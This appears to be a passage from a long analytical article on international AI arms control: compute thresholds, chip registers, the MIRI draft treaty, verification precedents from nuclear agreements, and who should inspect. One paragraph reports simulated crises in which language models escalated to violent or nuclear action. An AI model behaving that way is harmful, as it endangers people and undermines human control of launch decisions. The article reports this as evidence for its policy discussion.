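# Combining AI Arms-Control Agreements: Capability Limits That Rely on Separate Verification

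## What limits, verification and information exchange each do

In arms control, states agree to limit how many weapons they hold, where they put them, or whether they may build or use them at all. States have long restricted nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons, and researchers now ask whether similar agreements could restrict the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Any such agreement needs a rule and a way to check whether the other side follows it, but the two can be in separate documents. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check those members' nuclear material under separate agreements. The question for AI is whether an agreement that caps a capability and another that provides the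 checking would achieve more together than either would alone.

As of October 2026, no binding international limit on AI training appears to exist, so the evidence from experience comes from weapons agreements. For AI, there are only proposals, technical work and early diplomacy.

### The basic terms

An *instrument* is any agreed arrangement between states, whether a treaty, a political commitment, an inspection agreement or a communication channel.

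A *limit* is a rule that caps or forbids a capability, a quantity or a use. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to have no more than two missile-defence sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*). Limits can apply at different points in a weapon's life. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) distinguishes treaties that keep states from acquiring a technology (the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty), bans on making and stockpiling a weapon even though its underlying technology stays available (anti-personnel mines), ceilings on numbers (New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear forces) and rules about use in war.

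*Verification* means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps to a limit, as when IAEA inspectors measure and sample nuclear material and compare the results with what the state declared. States watch one another whether or not they have an agreement, which *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) calls monitoring. Monitoring becomes verification when someone compares the evidence with an obligation and decides whether the two match. Politics affects this step, and Patton and Podvig note that the same facts can lead to a public accusation or a quiet consultation.

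*Information exchange* covers the declarations, notifications and incident reports that states give one another, whether or not anyone checks them. Under New START, the United States and Russia sent each other data and notifications about their strategic forces.

*National technical means* are the tools a state uses to monitor another from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. When the two superpowers could not agree on the number of inspections for a complete ban on nuclear tests, they settled in 1963 for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each could monitor with its own sensors and satellites. These tools work better if the other side does not hide things. Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found ten clauses against interfering with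 such monitoring and seven against concealment, all in treaties between two states.

*On-site inspection* is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a facility, with agreed rights of access. In an extreme case, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched the trucks leaving its gate.

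### Complements and substitutes

Mayhew and colleagues write that none of the tools of verification is a "golden key" and that they "need to complement each other". We can test this claim in a thought experiment by removing one tool and asking how the value of another changes. The two are *complements* if the remaining tool becomes less valuable, and *substitutes* if it becomes more valuable because it now does a job that both did before.

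Let v(L) be the value to a state of a limit alone, v(C) the value of a checking arrangement alone, and v(L, C) the value of both together, each measured against having neither. The limit adds v(L, C) − v(C) when checking is in place and v(L) when it is not. The two are complements if the limit adds more with checking than without it, or equivalently if v(L, C) is greater than v(L) + v(C). They are substitutes if v(L, C) is less than that sum. Two measures can therefore be worth more together than either is alone and still be substitutes. For example, two satellites that photograph the same missile fields give a better picture than one, but the second adds less than it would have added on its own. Both may still be worth paying for, since one can fail.

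Nobody can put real numbers on v, and the answer may differ from one state to another, but past agreements sometimes provide evidence. After Russia suspended New START in 2023, both sides pledged to stay within its numerical limits but stopped all verification activities. Patton and Podvig judge that the remaining commitment is difficult to verify. The limits survived on paper, but each side had less reason to trust them, so limits and verification were complements in this case.

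Verification can also come before a limit. The IAEA was inspecting before the NPT existed, but only the material and facilities covered by particular safeguards agreements. The NPT then required every member without nuclear weapons to put all its peaceful nuclear material under such an agreement. The limit gave inspectors far more to check and a reason for checking it.

How much a limit needs verification depends on which state accepted it. In 1991 and 1992 the United States and Russia made parallel pledges to take nuclear weapons off their surface ships, without any provision for verification. Patton and Podvig consider it certain that American ships no longer carry them, because outsiders can follow US military planning and purchasing. They believe Russia also removed its weapons, but with much less confidence. An inspection agreement would have added little assurance about the American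 ships but a good deal about the Russian ones. It seems that the less outsiders can learn about a state by ordinary means, the more a limit on that state needs a second agreement to support it.

Data exchange and inspection can also be both complements and substitutes. Mayhew and colleagues explain that the system US and Soviet negotiators built in the 1980s rested on a regular exchange of data on every missile, launcher or bomber under the treaty, from the day it entered the accounts until its elimination or conversion. Inspectors then checked a selection. If the other side declared ten missiles at a base and an inspector finds twelve, the inspector has caught a false declaration. Without a declaration, the inspector learns only how many missiles are at that base. Declarations also make sampling more informative. Suppose a state has declared 40 bases and lied about four, and inspectors visit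 ten at random. The chance that they miss all four false entries is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 30%, so ten visits have about a 70% chance of exposing at least one lie, provided that inspectors can recognise it on the spot. Without the declarations, inspectors would learn rather little about the other thirty bases from those ten visits.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the same pair at odds. Several major powers blocked a verification protocol for it in 2001, and its members report voluntarily, with nobody checking. There, reporting occupies the place where inspection might have been. A government under pressure to accept a cap can make a similar move one step earlier and offer an annual declaration instead of the cap. Such an offer is not empty, which is why it can work as a substitute. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*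 (2023), a catalogue of treaties written for the US Congress, lists what transparency can buy: easier military planning, more confidence between wary rivals, less incentive for an opponent to attack. (It can also reveal weaknesses to an enemy, which is one reason states ration it.)

A new agreement can also weaken an existing one, which is worse than substituting for it. In *The Interaction of Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, the legal scholars Shaffer and Pollack (2010) argue that binding and non-binding instruments can be "antagonists", because states sometimes create a new provision, typically a soft one, to undermine an existing binding one. In the notation above, v(L, C) would then be less than v(L), meaning the state would be worse off with both instruments than with the old limit alone. In *Hard v. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack criticize earlier scholarship for looking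 almost exclusively at alternatives and complements. The criticism seems fair, and it means that a designer cannot assume that adding another AI agreement will do no harm.

### Why computing power is easier to count than capability

Developers make an AI model in a *training run*, a long computation that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit a large body of data. The computation runs on *AI chips*, processors that do many calculations at once. The largest runs use thousands of these chips in a *data centre*, a building or campus with the electricity, cooling and network links they need. Because chips differ in performance, analysts often measure a stock of them in *H100-equivalents*, with one Nvidia H100 chip as the unit.

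A *FLOP* is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation above which a developer must declare a run, or may not carry it out. The total comes from a simple product:

number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in actual use × seconds

An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at a precision common in training. Ten thousand of them running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of full speed would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer would have to declare that run.

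Most of these quantities leave some physical or commercial trace. Leklem and Maheshwari propose that a future AI inspectorate monitor power-grid data, semiconductor exports and patterns of cloud use. Lamberth and Scharre, writing about military AI, list three possible ways to verify limits on what is otherwise software: restrictions on computing hardware, intrusive inspection, and rules about features that an outsider can observe, such as a system's size or weight.

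Capability has no such unit. Someone has to test what a model can do and then decide whether the result is dangerous. Leklem and Maheshwari compare this with inspecting for sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use. A chemical inspector can check whether sarin is present, but an AI inspector looking at a cluster of chips has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and the same cluster may train medical models and cyberweapons. The tests would also become outdated quickly. Leklem and Maheshwari estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the inspection procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have stayed largely the same since 1997.

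Computing power is a proxy for what people ultimately want to limit, and one cannot tell from a count of operations what a model is for. It is attractive as a proxy because rivals might be able to agree on the count. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) starts from the worry that AI agreements might be infeasible even if states settled on the rules, because they could not verify compliance. It examines three types of nuclear agreement for evidence of how hard that problem is.

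### How much checking past agreements contain

Most discussion of arms control dwells on the well-inspected treaties, and they are not typical. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, took 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 out of a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University, and sorted them into four levels of oversight:

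- verified compliance, where inspectors have rights of access and can confirm what states report
- demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody checks
- consultation, where parties can raise concerns but no binding mechanism exists
- no oversight at all.

The bottom level has the most agreements, nearly 40% of the total. At the top level, states concluded 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, which expired in February 2026 without a successor. Tefera and colleagues think the bottom level's large share reflects a political choice, and that verification needs a rare moment when adversaries are both highly vulnerable and ready to trust each other.

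These figures are exploratory. The analysis came from a research sprint that, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* page, ran online for two days in April 2026 with more than 20 teams. The database's creators have written their own chapter on verification since the nineteenth century, which the Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* still lists as forthcoming. At least one classification looks wrong. Tefera and colleagues name the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s among the achievements of independent inspection, but Mayhew and colleagues report that the parties relied only on national technical means for the SALT agreements, as do Lamberth and Scharre. "Independent" is also imprecise for the INF Treaty and its successors, because the two rivals inspected each other.

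Counting agreements one at a time can also miss verification that is provided by another agreement or happens outside any agreement. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which capped American and Russian warheads, has no explicit verification provisions of its own and borrowed its verification from an earlier treaty. The test ban of 1963 needed no inspectors because each side could detect the forbidden explosions from home. So the 40% figure for agreements with no oversight in their text probably overstates the share that nobody could check, though the published analysis does not show by how much. The drop after the 1990s is harder to explain this way, because reclassifying one or two treaties would not turn the figures of 17 and zero into a steady trend.

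### Three ways to build the combination

States that want to limit AI could write *separate instruments*, one for the limit and one for verification, as with the NPT and the IAEA's safeguards agreements. They could then use an existing inspectorate, or start building one before they agree on the limit. But if the verification instrument lapsed, the limit would go unverified.

They could write *one agreement that contains both limit and verification*. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), also from the April sprint, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification, giving most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. The three highest scores went to the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), New START and the INF Treaty, at 58.69, 56.84 and 53.74. Each was a single package between two rivals. The 2015 nuclear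 deal with Iran came fourth, at 48.82, and the IAEA did the checking, so high intensity does not require that the parties inspect each other. The scores depend on weights that the team chose, and they describe what a treaty provides for, not whether anybody complied. A weakness of the single package is that the limit and the legal basis for inspecting it expire together, as they did when New START ended in February 2026.

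Governments could also settle for *information exchange without a limit*. The Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory but capped no weapons. Miars and colleagues still score it above the average for treaties on high-risk weapons, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids an entire class of weapon, scores 18.82. An information exchange might make a later limit more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a 2022 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests that each successful Cold War treaty raised the odds of another. But governments might equally use the exchange as a reason to refuse a limit.

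The sprint teams lean towards different approaches to AI. Miars and colleagues expect reporting duties and agreed triggers for action to be feasible for frontier models, but think deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to obtain or justify. Leklem and Maheshwari want a treaty with its own inspectorate, continuous monitoring of computing power, and inspections when something looks unusual. Both teams drew on the same centre's data, so the historical record alone probably does not settle the choice.

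## Setting an AI limit that can be checked

If one agreement sets an AI limit and another provides the verification, whoever drafts the limit has to consider what evidence inspectors could collect. The limit could restrict training computation, dangerous capabilities, certain lines of research, or military uses such as autonomous weapons and nuclear launch decisions. Each leaves different evidence, and some leave very little that a state would willingly show a rival.

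### What an outsider would have to observe

To check a cap on *training computation*, an outsider would need to know how many AI chips a state has, where they are, and whether they are training a model. Some domestic laws already use computation thresholds. According to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the EU's AI Act requires developers to run safety evaluations above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties above 10²⁶ FLOP. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the American, European and British arrangements all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and none includes an independent technical way to confirm them. An international cap would probably need one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI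 agreements or their verification. Seven include a register of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors.

An outsider checking a ban on dangerous capabilities would need access to the model and enough time to test it. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only by agreement with their developers. Testing also comes late, because a developer has to train the model first. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit capability, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will do before it is trained.

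Tests are also better at showing danger than at ruling it out. If a model helps a tester design a pathogen, it has that capability, but if it doesn't help, the tester may have prompted it badly or the model may have recognised the test. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that nobody can currently put an upper bound on a model's capabilities, and suggests using tests to look for unexpected improvement instead. If an agreement has frozen both computation and research, models should stop improving, so an unexplained gain would give inspectors a reason to investigate.

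*Military uses* leave even less to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes nuclear verification as relying on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent measurement for AI that would reveal a harmful outcome before it happens. A drone that picks its own targets may be physically identical to one that waits for an operator, so satellites might count the drones but could not show whether an operator chose their targets. The owner could also change one kind into the other with a software update after the inspectors leave.

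A rule that only humans may order a nuclear launch is appealing but would be hard to check. In simulated crises that Rivera and colleagues ran in 2024, which Fujimoto and Benz summarise, all five language models escalated, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues reported similar results in 2025 for twelve newer models. To check the rule, however, an outsider would have to see how warnings and orders move through another state's command system, which few nuclear powers would allow. The rule is also hard to define precisely. The US Department of Defense plans to connect nuclear command and control to a wider network in which AI organises and analyses incoming information. A human could give every order in such a system and still depend on AI analysis to know what was happening.

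The closest existing instrument for nuclear launch decisions is a 2024 political statement by the American and Chinese presidents, which affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons but included no arrangement for checking. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through transparency instead of agreed limits.

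### The MIRI draft agreement

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is meant to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence until developers can build it safely. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The researchers think such a system could cause human extinction, so they made the limits severe. The United States and China would lead the coalition. The draft covers both the limit and its verification, but the training rule and the chip rule are separate articles, so a designer could put them in separate agreements.

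The training rule has three thresholds:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP for *post-training*, which means further training of an existing model.
- Above 10²² FLOP, a state must report a permitted run in advance, let officials review its code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Developers need no approval below 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues kept the 10²⁴ and 10²² figures in the version they presented at a 2026 conference.

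The post-training threshold deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and for many of these they had published the *weights*, the internal numbers that make up a trained model. Governments cannot recall published weights, but they might be able to prevent large modifications to them.

The main cap is also below the amount of computation leading developers were already using to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required its members to scrap existing warships, as a precedent for a cap below current levels. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a word like "dangerous". Their precedent for using a number is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974,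 which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

A limit on computation still needs a counting rule. Chips can calculate at different numerical precisions, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations a second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. If an agreement counted only 16-bit equivalents, a developer could halve the reported total by switching to 8-bit. The draft therefore counts either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

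The chip rule covers any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power. States would have 120 days to find these clusters, register them and bring them into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Even a broken chip would stay in the register until officials certified its destruction. Koopmanschap and Barten found that, of the eight proposals they examined, only this one would consolidate chips in monitored facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

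### How the chip rule supports the training rule

The chip rule makes a forbidden run slow for anyone who stays outside the monitored facilities. At the same 10¹⁵ FLOP a second per chip and 40% utilisation (the share of full speed in actual use), sixteen chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. At that rate, they take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues make assumptions more favourable to the violator, with 8-bit calculation and 50% utilisation, and get 7.3 days and two years. The table shows the results for larger hidden clusters under both sets of assumptions.

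| Chips outside monitoring | Size of run | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 40% | 8-bit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 7.3 days |
| 16 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 289 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 12 days |

A negotiator should probably plan around the right-hand column, since a violator would choose the fastest method available. Scher and colleagues call running a secret project on a few chips for two years "somewhat impractical", which seems fair. But the protection depends on somebody finding larger clusters. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They consider 1,000 unclear, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. The worrying cases are clusters of roughly a hundred to a few thousand chips, which could finish a forbidden run within a year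 and might escape notice. Rahman, also at MIRI, finds that the 16-chip rule would not by itself secure the training cap against a well-resourced developer, and proposes stricter registration requirements for clusters.

The two rules are complements in the sense defined earlier. Without the chip rule, states would be promising to limit training in buildings that nobody has listed. The chip rule alone would give inspectors a list of clusters but no rule about what their owners may train. That list might still be useful, because a state that already knew where its rival's chips were could agree to a training cap more quickly.

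### How the limit drifts

A cap on operations limits how much computation goes into a model, but researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. Scher and colleagues, drawing on 2024 estimates by Ho and colleagues, say the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, a 10²⁴ FLOP run two years from now would match the capability of a 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP run today.

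Suppose instead that efficiency improved sixfold a year. After two years, a training run at the fixed threshold would be equivalent to a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods, 36 times the threshold. That is close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B, one of the largest models with published weights.

The lower threshold also allows more capable models over time. If training efficiency triples each year, a 10²² FLOP run would match today's 10²⁴ run after a little over four years. If it improves sixfold each year, that would take about two and a half years. Developers could then lawfully produce, without telling anyone, the kind of model the agreement was written to prevent.

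Progress may also be uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the required computation 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might get little warning of another such advance.

Lowering the thresholds would offset gains from better methods, but it would also make verification harder. If those gains are threefold each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to five chips after one year and about two after two years to keep the same control over capability. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could still track new chips and monitor known facilities as thresholds fall. They argue that finding hidden facilities would not remain feasible, because small ones look like ordinary buildings and there are many more places to search. This is the main reason the MIRI draft also restricts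 research. The threefold trend comes from a period when anybody could work on better methods, and a ban that slowed their development would keep the thresholds useful for longer.

### Computation spent when a model is used

A training cap also doesn't limit *inference*, the computation used to run a finished model. Models can often do better on a hard problem if they use more computation to work through it, an approach that OpenAI's o-series made prominent. A developer who could no longer train a larger model could still give an existing one more computation, or run many copies of it at once.

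Inspectors could not deal with this by adding up all the computation in a data centre. Under the earlier assumptions, ten thousand chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, more than a hundred times the cap on a single training run. All of it could be lawful if the chips were used only to answer users' questions. Inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference and, if the agreement also limited inference, harmless uses from dangerous ones.

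The MIRI draft partly addresses the first task. It would let officials restrict the connections between chips, their speed and their numerical precision, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference does. The second task is harder. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They accepted this gap because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence research through inference alone. That judgement may no longer hold when an agreement enters into force. Scher, writing in 2026, expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by then, perhaps all of it.

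A limit on inference might therefore have to cover particular activities. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, with physical access and permission to read messages, code and computing logs. Inspectors could see how much computation a company uses to run models for its own research, and could limit how long AI agents work without supervision. They could also check post-training by measuring how much a model improved. The commentary plausibly argues that companies already keep most of the necessary records. However, the proposal is untested, and inspectors inside a company cannot see projects elsewhere.

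### Who would revise the threshold

Under the MIRI draft, a Coalition Technical Body would test declared models to see what a given amount of computation can now achieve, then propose new thresholds. Its Director-General could change the training thresholds or the cluster size immediately if waiting posed a security risk. An emergency change would last thirty days, after which it would need approval from an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, either of which could veto it.

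This is fast by treaty standards. The draft also provides for a review conference every three years, but with a threefold annual gain, what can be achieved under a fixed threshold would grow 27-fold between conferences. The emergency power is therefore useful, but the veto limits it, because a government that benefited from the old threshold could let a stricter one lapse after a month.

The veto can still be defended, because few governments would let an international official tighten a limit on their most valuable industry without any way to refuse. One possible compromise is to write a schedule of falling thresholds into the agreement. Both governments would consent to the reductions in advance and would need a joint decision to stop them. But the schedule would rest on a forecast of technical progress, and one large advance could make it obsolete.

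### Restricting research

An outsider verifying a ban on lines of research would have to observe what people are trying to find out. The MIRI draft would restrict work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training methods that escape monitored facilities, and on better AI chips. In his 2026 paper, Scher asks how governments could verify such restrictions, but he does not settle exactly which research they should forbid.

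A chip register would not be enough. Barnett, also at MIRI, estimated in 2025 that researchers had developed around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. That is less than half the size of the largest cluster the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

Inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers trying to advance the frontier eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to notice. The people with the necessary skills probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to track many of them. Scher also expects that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure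 speculative.

He lists 28 possible mechanisms, including five that are not verification in the usual sense, such as educating researchers about the rules. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to work best for secret projects, and he favours automated review of known organisations' code and of how they use their models.

Scher also suggests connecting the research ban to the chip register. Inspectors would review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for undeclared methods. A secret group might discover a better method on eight chips, but it would probably want a large cluster to exploit it, and the large clusters would be under inspection. Inspections could therefore deny the group much of the benefit, even though they would not find the group. They would fail if the group also had a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult challenge.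 Once AI systems can do the research themselves, such a project would need chips but few human experts, so fewer people could report it.

Scher is unsure how easy verification would be. Some mechanisms, such as interviews and whistleblower channels, could start quickly, while others need substantial development. A research ban therefore seems useful for supporting a computation cap, but it looks like a poor replacement for one.

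### Can states count and cap AI?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the whole approach rests on a category error. Arms control, they argue, counts weapons and caps them, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over the inputs to it, such as chips, factories, talent and energy. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon with "no inspectable change in inventory". They conclude that computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity are all unsuited to inspections or ceilings. (Claude, an AI model, wrote much of the section that contains this argument, according to the article's opening footnote. That does not make the argument wrong.)

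They seem right about the model, because its capability has no unit to count, but the hardware may still be countable. AI chips are physical objects with few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips, and that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. AI Frontiers proposes comparing these suppliers' production and sales records with what each country declares.

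Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the hardware chokepoints are real. They want the United States to use them through strict export controls on chips, cloud access and even "the chips already in the wild". To enforce such controls, officials would need to know who has which chips, which is much of the information an arms-control inspector would want. Their policy therefore assumes that governments can track a fair number of chips.

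A chip count could support a limit on very large projects well before it was accurate enough to support a limit as low as MIRI's. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, even without the right to inspect anything. But if governments accounted for 99% of the chips, about 200,000 would still be missing, enough for 200 hidden clusters of 1,000 chips each. Smuggling also makes chips harder to count. Dodge and Hochberg cite a February 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips.

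The general-purpose objection is also old. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and discusses several critics who consider the two technologies too different. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful without a close match, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too. Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or, at higher enrichment, a bomb, and the IAEA accounts for the material without having to know what its owner intends. A more important difference for a cap is that the computation needed for a given AI capability may fall threefold every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not.

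Dodge and Hochberg also have a political objection that better counting alone would not answer. They expect American courts and agencies to enforce an AI agreement at home while the Chinese government ignores it, so the limit would bind only one side. If they are right, a register that each government filled in for itself would be worth little, and the limit's value would depend on whether each side could check the other's figures.

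## Choosing who verifies

If two governments want to check each other's figures on AI, they have to decide who does the checking. They could each rely on their own technical means, inspect each other, bring in an existing agency, or build a new inspectorate. These options differ in cost, how much inspectors get to see, whether anyone else believes the findings, and how soon the work can start. They also differ in whether checking can begin before the limit is in force, and four older agreements provide evidence on that.

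### Four possible verifiers

A state can use its *own technical means* at once and without anyone's permission, and the large powers already have most of the equipment. But satellites can detect only what shows from outside. The findings also convince mainly the government that produced them, which may not want to publish its evidence because that would show rivals how good its sensors are. Members without satellites have to rely on what a larger member tells them.

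Under *mutual inspection*, states send inspectors into each other's facilities, and two governments can arrange this fairly quickly. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States founded its On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988, the year after it signed the INF Treaty. The cost depends heavily on how many states take part. Two states need two inspection teams, but if ten states all inspected one another, there would be ninety pairings of inspector and host. A state accused of a violation can also object that a rival wrote the report.

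*An existing agency* has staff, legal standing and members who are used to it. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. It can inspect and report but cannot punish, though its 35-member Board of Governors can refer violations it finds to the UN Security Council. The Board reserves 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. The agency's main asset is probably its credibility. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, IAEA reports showed that Iran was at first still complying, which few people outside Iran would have believed from Iran's own officials.

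*A new inspectorate* can hire the right experts and get powers that suit the technology, but its members have to agree on those powers and then fund it for decades. The organisation that runs the nuclear test-ban monitoring network has nearly 300 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year, according to its own factsheet (CTBTO, 2026). It has been building the network since the 1990s and has not quite finished.

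### What earlier negotiators chose

Leklem and Maheshwari sorted the 99 verification mechanisms in their treaty data by who does the inspecting. The parties inspected each other in 95% of the mechanisms in bilateral agreements, while an institution did the inspecting in 47.4% of those in multilateral agreements. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, also from the April 2026 sprint, breaks the figures down further. Mutual inspection accounts for 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. Of the 38 multilateral mechanisms, 20 (53%) use mutual inspection, 10 (26%) use a body that the treaty created, and 8 (21%) use an existing outside body.

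Leklem and Maheshwari see a strong precedent here for an institutional AI inspectorate. The precedent seems weaker than that, because even with many members, negotiators left slightly more than half of the mechanisms to the parties themselves. The figures also count mechanisms and not treaties, so a treaty that provides for ten kinds of inspection counts ten times. (The two teams don't quite agree on the number of agreements either. Leklem and Maheshwari find the 99 mechanisms in 33 treaties, Chennery and colleagues in 31.)

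Institutions do stand out in the most confrontational work, *challenge inspections*, which follow an accusation or suspicion and fall outside the routine schedule. Chennery and colleagues find that institutions conduct 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they run only 21 of the 99 mechanisms. About 43% of institutional mechanisms therefore involve a challenge, compared with 5% of those that the parties run themselves. The numbers are small, but the difference is large enough to take seriously. Institutions also get access to whole areas more often, while mutual inspectors tend to examine particular items in depth. Leklem and Maheshwari add that institutions use remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of mutual inspectors.

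Miars and colleagues gave their two highest verification scores, both above 56 out of 100, to START I and New START, which used mutual inspection. Two agreements with many members scored lower, with 36.47 for Open Skies and less than 19 for the Biological Weapons Convention. Miars and colleagues conclude that multilateral settings produce weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. They attribute the strongest regimes to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks. That explanation fits START well, but not the Iran deal, which came fourth although only Iran had to accept inspectors.

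The ranking also depends on how the team weighted the six variables in the score. It gave a weight of 2.0 each to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and 1.5 each to automatic triggers and how much of a weapon's life the checks cover. It gave lower weights to the independence of the inspectors and provisions on national technical means, because it regards them as institutional background rather than verification.

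The choice of weights can reverse a ranking, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the two lighter variables each have a weight of 1.0, so that the weights add up to 9. Treaty A scores 60 for number of mechanisms and 0 for independence, treaty B scores 20 and 60, and they are equal on everything else. With the chosen weights, these two variables add (2 × 60 + 0) / 9 = 13.3 points to A's total and (2 × 20 + 60) / 9 = 11.1 to B's, so A ranks higher. With equal weights, A gets 60 / 6 = 10 points and B gets 80 / 6 = 13.3, so B ranks higher. Miars and colleagues built their online tool so that users can change the weights and see the effect on the rankings. START I's lead over the Biological Weapons Convention is wide enough that it would probably hold under most reasonable weights. But someone who wants to know whether inspectors should be independent can't find out from a score that already gives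 independence a low weight.

### Inspectors before the ban: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

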